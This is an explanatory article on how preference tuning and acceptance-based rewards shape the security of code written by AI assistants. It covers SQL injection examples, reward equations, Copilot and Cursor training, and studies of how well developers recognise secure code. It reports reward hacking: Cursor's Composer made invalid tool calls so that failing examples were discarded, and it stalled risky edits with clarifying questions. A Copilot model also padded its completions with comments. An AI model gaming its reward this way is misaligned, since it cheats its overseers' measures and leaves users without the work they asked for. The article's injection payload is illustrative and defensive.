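# Preference tuning and the security of AI-generated code

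## The question and the training methods behind it

Preference tuning trains a language model by having a judge compare or score its outputs, then making the kind of output the judge favoured more likely. AI companies use this method, among others, to build coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, which write software from a request in plain English or finish a line that a programmer has begun. The judge is often a person, either a paid annotator who rates answers or a developer whose decision to keep a suggestion is recorded. It can also be another language model or a software tool. A judge may favour code because it looks right and works, but such code can still let an attacker in.

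### One login query, written two ways

Take the login page of a website. The program behind it receives a name and a password and looks for a matching row in a database, to which it sends commands in a language called SQL. A Python programmer could write the lookup in either of these ways:

```python
# Joined: build one string out of the pieces
query = ("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
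         "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
db.execute(query)

# Parameterised: send the values separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?",
           (name, password))
```

(A real site would store only a scrambled form of each password. The example leaves that out.) An ordinary test creates a user called alice, checks that the right password lets her in and checks that a wrong one does not. Both versions pass. Now suppose an attacker types `alice` as the name and `x' OR 'a'='a` as the password. In the joined version the apostrophe after the x closes the password early, and the database receives this:

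```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row in the table, and the attacker gets in. With the parameterised query, the database searches for a user whose password is that exact string and finds none.

The attack is SQL injection. The string follows an example in *CWE-89*, the entry on SQL injection in a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry recommends parameterised queries because they keep data apart from commands without relying on the programmer to remember to do it each time.

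The joined query has a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or *CWE*, is a public numbered list of types of flaw. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* has 956 of them, in software and hardware. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances. For example, if the name and password could only come from a fixed list inside the program, the query's code would look the same, but nobody could exploit it.

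*Functional correctness* is a different property, meaning that the code does what its user asked for. Researchers usually judge it by running tests, and the test above does not distinguish between the two queries. A security flaw does sometimes show up as an ordinary bug, but only if a tester tries an input that triggers it. Here, that could be the surname O'Reilly, because the apostrophe breaks the joined query.

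### What comes before preference tuning

A model acquires most of its coding ability in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text that includes public code. The result is called a *base model*. Prediction favours common patterns, so if programmers often build queries by joining strings, a model that predicts their code well will often do so too. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, attributes the models' insecurity to pretraining because they learn to imitate public repositories that nobody has vetted for security.

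Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, checked the Stack v2, a large open dataset for training code models, against the version histories of nearly all open-source projects. They looked for files that a programmer had later changed with a note citing a CVE, the public identifier of a known vulnerability. The cleaned and deduplicated edition of the dataset still contained 19,944 such files in their unfixed form, about one file in 4,400, and the fixes cited 6,947 different vulnerabilities. The true share of flawed files is probably a good deal higher, because the method misses flaws that nobody has found and fixes that don't cite a CVE. Jahanshahi and Mockus also concede that, while it is plausible that flawed training data leads to flawed output, there is still no direct empirical confirmation.

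Among studies of single flaws, *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) comes closest to such confirmation, though its evidence is suggestive rather than decisive. It tracked one pattern of path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to share, across projects on GitHub. The researchers then asked several popular chatbots for the same kind of code. The flaw appeared in 76 of 80 answers, and in 56 of 80 when the prompt asked for secure code. These chatbots had been through all the later stages of training, so those stages had not removed the pattern, but the experiment cannot show which stage was responsible for it.

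The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the classic account, describes how OpenAI made its InstructGPT models from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. The model picks up the habits of whoever wrote the examples, good or bad, so if the examples contain joined queries, it learns to write joined queries.

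Preference tuning usually follows, and the case for it fits code rather well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a coding assistant that needs to know common programming mistakes in order to correct them. When it writes its own code, however, it should draw on the high-quality code in its training data, which may be rare. On this view, a model that builds queries by joining strings may well be able to write parameterised ones, and preference tuning is meant to make it do so more often.

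### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known form of preference tuning is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which starts with comparisons between answers. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also recorded details about the answers, such as made-up facts, violent content and harmful advice, but the list of details had no item for the security of code.

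To turn choices into numbers, researchers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two answers to it, *r* is the score or reward, and ≻ means "is preferred to". The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

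Suppose the parameterised query scores 2 and the joined query scores 1. *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*¹ is about 2.72, so the model predicts that judges will pick the parameterised query 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%.

We can also calculate the score gap from the judges' choices, and this is the direction that matters for security. If judges overlook the injection problem and choose at random, the fitted gap is zero. If 55% of them prefer the joined query, perhaps because it is simpler to read, the secure version scores 0.2 points lower.

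A *reward model* is a second neural network that learns to produce these scores, so that nobody has to ask a person about every new answer. Its training minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

𝒟 is the set of comparisons, *y_w* is the winning answer in a pair, *y_l* is the losing one, and φ is the reward model's adjustable parameters. 𝔼 means an average. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 1, and 1.31 for a pair that it orders incorrectly with the same gap.

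Now the language model itself can train against the reward model. It writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally one called PPO) adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Training on fresh, newly scored outputs in this way is *online reinforcement learning*. The full objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

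In this formula, 𝒟 supplies only the prompts. π_θ is the language model in training, with parameters θ, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it answers *x* with *y*. π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. 𝔻_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π_θ has moved from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives the usual shortcut for computing the divergence, which is to have the model in training write an answer, add up the log-probabilities that each model assigns to the answer's tokens, and subtract one total from the other.

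The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that without the penalty, the language model may exploit those mistakes and start producing nonsense that scores well. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

But the penalty also ties the tuned model to the habits of the model it started from. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of the objective:

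$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best possible model π* takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes the joined query 80% of the time and the parameterised query 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the parameterised query 1 point higher. With β = 1, the parameterised query's share rises to about 40%. With β = 0.5, which penalises departures from the reference model less, it rises to about 65%. If the two scores are equal, it stays at 20% however small β is.

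In theory, preference tuning that carries no information about security should not change a model's tendency to write secure or insecure code. But training only approximates the ideal solution, and a reward model may favor features that happen to correlate with secure or insecure code. General preference tuning could therefore make code more or less secure without anyone intending it.

### Skipping the reward model

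*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, reaches for the same solution without a reward model or online reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the last equation so that it expresses the reward in terms of the two language models, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The awkward term *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a file of preferred and rejected answers:

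$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average is over 𝒟, which is again a set of comparisons. The only new symbol is the ratio ρ, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. At the start, ρ equals 1 for both answers, so its logarithm is 0 and the loss is 0.69, the value for a coin toss. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the difference inside σ is about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight. The loss no longer has a separate penalty for drifting, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty remains implicit through the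 reference model, which is the denominator of ρ.

### Who does the judging

These formulas don't depend on who or what chose *y_w* over *y_l*. The choice could come from a person, an *AI judge* (a language model that compares or grades outputs, often under written principles), or software that runs or inspects the code without subjective judgment.

Developers often use software to judge code because a computer can check so much of the work. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes one system, AceCoder, whose developers had a language model write 16 tests for each programming problem and threw out the invalid ones. They built preference pairs from the share of tests each program passed, without any person comparing programs, and fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Other developers skip the reward model and reward the language model directly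 for passing the tests, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as "security alignment" of code models. The labels come from a *static analyser*, a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it. A program that the analyser flags becomes the rejected answer, and a repaired program that it passes becomes the preferred one. People influence the labels only indirectly, by writing the CWE entries and the analyser's rules. Much of the work on code models that uses the word "alignment" involves no human feedback, though a reader might assume from the word that people had approved the results.

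The model can learn from the difference between the two login queries only if the judge detects it. A person or an AI judge might not notice it. A test suite gives both queries the same score unless one of the tests contains an attack. A static analyser with a working rule for CWE-89 would pick the parameterised query, but it might miss a flaw that its rules do not cover.

An assistant may have learned to write insecure code during pretraining, so insecure code alone is not evidence for or against preference tuning. Three questions need separate answers. Does general preference tuning, which aims at helpful answers, change how secure the code is? Does tuning aimed at security make the code more secure, and does the code still work afterwards? Can the people, models and tools that label code as secure do so accurately enough to make the results trustworthy?

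## What coding assistants are rewarded for

Developers judge a coding assistant's suggestions, mostly without thinking of it that way, when they accept them, reject them or type past them. The company behind the assistant can record these choices. The *acceptance rate* is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have published fairly detailed accounts of how such records shape their models.

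### GitHub Copilot: accepted code and retained code

Copilot's most widely used feature, completion, proposes the rest of a line, or several lines, at the cursor. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a 2025 account of a new completion model, explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate. This favoured large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub therefore began to optimise also for accepted-and-retained characters, the suggested text that developers accept and then leave in the file.

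GitHub uses these measures to decide which models to release. The reward in training is something else. GitHub first trained the model on code from nearly 10 million repositories and fine-tuned it to fill gaps in the middle of a file. It then applied a reinforcement learning algorithm of its own, with rewards and penalties along three axes:

- *Quality* means code that has valid syntax, compiles and follows the project's style.
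- *Relevance* means staying on task and fitting the surrounding code.
- *Helpfulness* means saving the developer manual effort and preferring modern APIs, the interfaces through which a program calls a library or service.

Both login queries from the previous section could score well on all three. The preference for modern APIs might improve security as a side effect when a library has replaced a dangerous function with a safer one. But a programmer can still pass a query built by joining strings to the newest database library.

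Before a release, GitHub runs tests on the completed code, has an AI judge score completions on the same three axes, and lets its own developers try the model. Finally, it runs an A/B test in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. The 2025 model delivered 20% more accepted-and-retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. GitHub had also changed the training data, the fine-tuning and the model's speed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

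An early version of the reward led the model to write longer completions padded with comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. GitHub recognised this as reward hacking and added penalties for unnecessary comments. Padding is easy to see, which makes it easier to correct, but a missing security check is much harder to notice. GitHub's planned refinements to the reward concern whether code builds and passes its tests, whether an edit advances the user's aim without bloat, and whether it uses up-to-date libraries.

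A second Copilot model predicts the next edit a developer will want to make, which may be several lines away from the cursor. GitHub first trained it on pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review. These show only finished work, and the model tended not to edit unfinished code. So GitHub recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code, and used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate their edits.

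Imitation could not explicitly teach the model what a bad suggestion looks like, so GitHub added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading edits against written criteria. The criteria cover both whether an edit is correct and whether it is easy to read on the screen. GitHub's engineers regularly study the trained model's outputs and revise the criteria when they find new signs of an unhelpful edit. GitHub then uses an A/B test of developers' reactions to decide whether a candidate is good enough to ship. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and rejected them all before another passed in November.

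### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor uses acceptance more directly. Its Tab model predicts the user's next action after every typed character or cursor movement, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company turned those keypresses into a reward.

Cursor wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions. One way to do this is to train a second, smaller model to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion, and to hide suggestions the user is unlikely to accept. Copilot has used this approach with a small model that runs on the user's computer and uses information such as whether the user accepted the previous suggestion. GitHub reported in February 2023 that this model had cut unwanted suggestions by 4.5%. Cursor instead wanted the Tab model itself to learn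 when not to make a suggestion.

In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion above that threshold and otherwise show nothing. The same method works for any threshold *t*, because a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection gives an expected reward of *p* − *t*.

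Cursor then adjusts the model with a *policy gradient* method. "Policy" is the technical word for a model that chooses actions, and the method rests on this equation:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\; R(s,a)\,\big]$$

*J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the action the model takes (a particular suggestion, or none) and π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability of that action. ∇_θ log π_θ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ to make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward *R* pushes the model towards suggestions that users accepted and away from those they rejected. With Jain's numbers, an acceptance is weighted three times as heavily as a rejection. The user's opinion of the code, including any worry about its safety, affects training only through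 *R*.

The equation holds only for actions that the current model has produced, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data on how users react to it. In September 2025 each round took one and a half to two hours. Jain contrasts this with the usual practice of training on fixed datasets or paying people to label outputs.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. GitHub's later releases of its next-edit model showed a similar pattern. The last column below multiplies the two changes to estimate the change in the number of accepted suggestions. The estimate assumes that the companies' percentages are relative changes and that developers did the same amount of coding.

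| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | about +1% |

In the last three rows, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the acceptance rate rose mostly because they had fewer to reject. Having fewer to reject helps developers concentrate, but the higher rate is only weak evidence that the accepted code improved in any respect, including security.

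### What this reward could do to security

Suppose developers accept the joined login query and the parameterised one equally often, 40% of the time. Under the simplified Tab reward, each earns 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 on average, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer either, even though the joined query lets an attacker in. The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentive, and the example doesn't show that any product has followed it.

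A function that opens whatever file a website's visitor requests needs a few extra lines to be secure. These lines check that the file is inside the shared folder, which prevents path traversal. If they make the suggestion slower to read and acceptance falls from 40% to 35%, the expected reward falls by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10. If acceptance fell below 25%, showing nothing would earn a higher expected reward than showing the secure version.

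How far the model moves depends on the rest of the training. If it starts out writing each version half the time, a reward gap of 0.05 would raise the insecure version's share to about 62% under the drift penalty described in the previous section, with β = 0.1. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest reward would write the insecure version every time.

The reward could also favor the more secure program. If developers noticed the check and liked it, acceptance might rise to 45% and the reward to 0.20. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether developers can tell which program is more secure, and whether they care when they press Tab. Jain also notes that the real reward is more complicated, since it accounts for the size of a suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. A longer secure version might therefore earn a higher or lower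 reward than in this example.

### Composer: learning from working sessions

Cursor's Composer is an agent that can read and edit a project's files and run commands over many steps. It learns through reinforcement learning, first in simulated projects and then from real users.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the simulated kind. The main reward reflects how correct and succinct the code is and how well it follows software engineering principles. Cursor adds smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for clumsy behaviour, such as leaving to-do items unfinished, and for taking too long over easy tasks. The report doesn't specify the engineering principles, which may include security. Rewarding succinctness could discourage defensive code like the folder check, but not the parameterised login query, which is shorter than the joined one.

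For the second kind, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It uses these to adjust the model's weights, then tests the new version for any serious decline. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle starts again.

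In a March 2026 A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not give margins of error or say how long an edit must remain in the code to count as persisting.

Cursor has disclosed a case of reward hacking in its Composer model. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to make invalid calls so that the example would be discarded and it would avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

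In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the reward made the model stop asking and start editing. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's simplified reward has the same structure, but there the restraint is intended. Showing nothing earns 0, which is more than the expected reward for any suggestion with less than a 25% chance of acceptance.

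Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people with work to finish will object, and each attempted hack then serves as a bug report. This is persuasive for failures that users notice, such as an agent that keeps breaking its tools or asking questions. But a login page with an injection flaw works as requested, so the user has no reason to complain and the edit stays in the codebase. Timing makes this worse, because Composer mostly receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a vulnerability may go undiscovered for months.

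However, a company doesn't have to wait for users to object. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which covers a later model, describes a way to correct a single mistake in a long session. Cursor inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities more closely without the hint. The same method could be used with a reminder to use parameterised queries. Cursor reports uses ranging from coding style to communication, but none for security.

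### What the published descriptions leave open

OpenAI has published less detail about its coding agent, Codex. It trained codex-1, the original model behind Codex, with reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks (OpenAI, 2025). The stated goals were for the model to match human style and preferences in pull requests, to follow instructions precisely, and to keep running tests until they passed.

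None of these published reward descriptions from GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI lists security, but this does not prove that the companies' actual rewards ignore it. GitHub, for example, has described the ideas behind its next-edit grader but not the full criteria. "Human preferences" about pull requests could include a reviewer's refusal to approve an unsafe query. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* reports that the training tasks for a later model, GPT-5-Codex, included code review, and a good reviewer looks for vulnerabilities. Any of these companies might also remove insecure examples from its training data without announcing it.

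GitHub connects developers' feedback with security in one document, a March notice titled *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). In it, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. Business and Enterprise customers were exempt. The data can include suggestions that a user accepted or modified, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub told users that taking part would help its models offer "more accurate and secure code pattern suggestions".

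GitHub could teach its model to write more secure code by training on developers' corrections, such as when a developer rewrites a query built by joining strings as a parameterised one. But GitHub's evidence came from earlier training on Microsoft employees' data. The specific improvement it named was a higher acceptance rate in several programming languages, and it gave no figure for security.

### Filters and checks outside the reward

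GitHub's clearest security efforts act on code after the model has written it. In February 2023 GitHub launched a filter for Copilot's suggestions. The filter used language models to approximate a static analyser quickly enough to work while the developer types. It targeted SQL injection, path injection (the path traversal problem again), and passwords and keys written directly into code. When it recognised one of these patterns, Copilot was supposed to block the suggestion and offer another.

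Codeium, a rival assistant, tested the filter on those three flaws that November. Copilot still produced all three, according to Cognition's *GitHub Copilot's Security Filters Don't Work* (2023). Codeium had a commercial reason to publish this, and one demonstration per flaw cannot establish how often the filter failed. The demonstrations do show that, at least in 2023, the filter missed simple cases of the kind GitHub had advertised it would block.

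The newer checks rely on conventional security tools. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) reports that since October 2025, Copilot's agent has run CodeQL, a static analyser, on the code it writes. The agent also searches for exposed keys and passwords and looks up newly added software packages in a database of known security problems. GitHub says the package check covers malware and vulnerabilities rated High or Critical, so it may let less severe ones through. An AI reviewer also reads the code. If any of these checks finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request.

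The AI reviewer may be unreliable. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave Copilot's review feature code samples with known vulnerabilities and found that it frequently missed serious ones, including SQL injection. That is a reason to value the static analyser that runs beside it. The checks are on by default, but a project's administrators can turn individual ones off, for instance when CodeQL takes too long (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026).

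In June 2026, GitHub extended the checks to other companies' agents working on its site, including Claude and Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). GitHub said the checks had by then prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. We can't judge how well they work from this figure without also knowing how many pull requests were checked and how many flaws got through. GitHub still leaves the final judgment to people. Its bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but GitHub does not accept a report merely because the agent proposed insecure code, since it expects a human to review that code.

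A filter can make a product safer while the underlying model keeps producing the same flaws. The filter might still affect training indirectly. If the agent repairs a query before the developer sees it, and the company later trains on the code the developer accepted, the model will learn from the repaired version. GitHub has not described doing this deliberately.

### Training models to find vulnerabilities

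In 2025 and 2026, the leading AI companies began to describe training their models for security, mostly to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that a small research team worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that model as the first one the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities.

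Patching comes closest to secure coding, because the model has to write a safe replacement that still does the original job. Anthropic described its work on patching as preliminary. Claude judged 15% of its own patches equivalent to human-written ones, though others may have been valid but different fixes. Anthropic treated making new software secure by design as a subject that still needed discussion.

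Google has put much of its published effort into dedicated security tools. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced CodeMender, an agent that automatically improves code security, and *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a specialised security model. OpenAI sells a comparable service, Codex Security. By June 2026 it had scanned more than 30 million sets of code changes, and OpenAI counted over 500,000 findings that its software had automatically marked as fixed.

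A model that can find an injection flaw when someone asks it to look for one may still write the same flaw when someone asks for a login page. The skill should make secure code easier to produce, but the model also has to apply it unasked, and a reward for finding flaws doesn't directly teach that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says Astra can find previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Its section on training covers reasoning and adherence to safety policies but doesn't mention secure coding. Finding flaws and writing secure code can improve at different rates. Veracode, which sells security testing, found in *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model* that Sol scored only two percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 at generating secure code, although OpenAI had presented Sol as its strongest cybersecurity model yet.

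## How well people and AI judges recognise the more secure program

A rating or a keypress can teach a model about security only if the person behind it can tell which program is safer. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested how well developers can do this and compared them with language models. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, has 1,364 pairs of Python programs. For 1,219 of the pairs, a computer supplies the reference answer:

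- *Correctness* (660 pairs) sets a human-written solution against a language model's attempt that fails at least one test.
- *Efficiency* (352 pairs) compares two working programs, and the better one makes the processor execute fewer instructions.
- *Security* (207 pairs) sets a program that a static analyser flagged as vulnerable against a repaired version by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that the analyser no longer flagged.

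The other 145 pairs record which program developers preferred overall, and the only reference answer is the developers' own agreement. The researchers drew pairs from 309 programming tasks and asked three developers which program in each pair they would rather use. They kept only the pairs on which the choices didn't conflict, which were fewer than half.

Eighteen developers judged the pairs of programs, with three judging each pair and the majority deciding the verdict. Two-thirds of them had computer science degrees and 95% had programmed for more than two years, but the researchers did not recruit security specialists. A tie earned half a point, the same as guessing would earn on average.

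| Judged on | Accuracy | Ties | Right when they chose (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | about 19% | about 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | about 11% | about 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | about 74% | about 87% |

### What 59.7% means

The developers' accuracy of 59.7% is close to chance mainly because they called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure, and each tie counted as half right. Ties contributed about 37 points to the score, and correct choices contributed the other 22.7. The developers chose a program in only 26.1% of the pairs, and they were right in about 87% of those. These percentages correspond to 153 ties, 47 right choices and 7 wrong ones.

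On security, the developers' main failure was missing the difference between the two programs. On efficiency, they seldom called a tie, but they picked the slower program about a fifth of the time. They were right more often on the security pairs where they did choose a program, partly because those were probably the clearest cases.

Some judgements were outright mistakes. In one pair, all three developers preferred the unsafe program. Both programs look up a running process by its number. The unsafe one uses `os.popen`, which passes the whole command to the operating system's shell, so an attacker who controls the number can add a command of their own. The other uses `subprocess.run` to start the lookup program directly, so the attacker's text is not run as a command. The unsafe program has the same kind of flaw as the joined login query.

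The developers rated their confidence as high for 80.8% of the security judgments and very high for the other 19.2%, so a company could not improve such labels by discarding the ones its annotators doubted. They also didn't rush, spending about 9 minutes each on a security or efficiency pair, compared with 6.8 minutes on a correctness pair. Across the benchmark, three judgments took 23.4 minutes of work and would cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage.

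In the reference answer, "secure" means only that the analyser no longer flagged the program after GPT-4o repaired it. An analyser may flag SHA-1, an outdated way of computing a short fingerprint of some data, even in a program that only uses the fingerprints to spot duplicate photographs. A developer could reasonably call that program and its repair equally secure. Some of the 153 ties may be of this kind, though Liu and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge, and the developers' notes support that explanation.

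### What a reward model could learn from these votes

Suppose a company fitted a reward model to the 207 security votes. If it discarded the ties, it would keep 54 pairs, and the secure program would win 47 of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds of 47 to 7 give an average score gap of about 1.9. If the company instead counted each tie as half a win for each program, the gap would be about 0.4. For the earlier example of a model that writes the parameterised query 20% of the time, with β = 1, a gap of 1.9 would raise that share to about 63%, while a gap of 0.4 would raise it only to about 27%.

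These figures average over many kinds of flaw, and a reward model can learn a large reward gap for flaws that developers recognise and none for those they overlook. Discarding ties does not help with the overlooked flaws, because it leaves the reward model with no examples of them. A language model trained on such rewards might learn to avoid only the flaws that developers recognise.

Ordinary annotators would probably do worse than CodePrefBench's developers, who were judging security, because most annotators compare answers for overall quality. An annotator who sees no security difference has to choose for another reason, such as readability, and the reward model learns that preference instead.

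In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a code change that contained two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic algorithm. Reviewers told to look for security problems were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as reviewers who got no such instruction. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the change.

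A company could get better labels by asking about security separately. The improvement would probably be limited, since the developers in CodePrefBench were asked that question and still judged three-quarters of the pairs equally secure.

### Confidence in code that an assistant wrote

Developers judge a coding assistant's suggestions while trying to get something else done. The best-known study of how this affects security is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, worked on security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model (not today's agent of the same name), and fourteen worked without one.

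When asked to add a student to an SQL database, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. The assistant often built its queries by joining strings. People with the assistant also did worse at encrypting a message, signing one, and confining file access to one folder. Results on a task in C were mixed.

On all five tasks, the people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. On the folder task, assistant users whose answers were insecure also trusted the assistant more, with an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those whose answers were secure.

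The study also recorded how often people copied the assistant's code into their own, which is close to what Copilot and Cursor count as acceptance. On the SQL task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for those with experience. The gap was similar on the encryption task, but there was almost none on the signing and folder tasks. A reward based on acceptance would count each copy as approval, regardless of the person's security experience.

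The study's statistical evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. In a regression over all the tasks that controlled for experience, the assistant's effect on security had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In the separate regressions for each task, none of the assistant's effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, describe the findings as fragmented and blame inconsistent methods. They compare the result of Perry and colleagues with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which an assistant helped novice programmers write code that worked slightly better and was no less secure.

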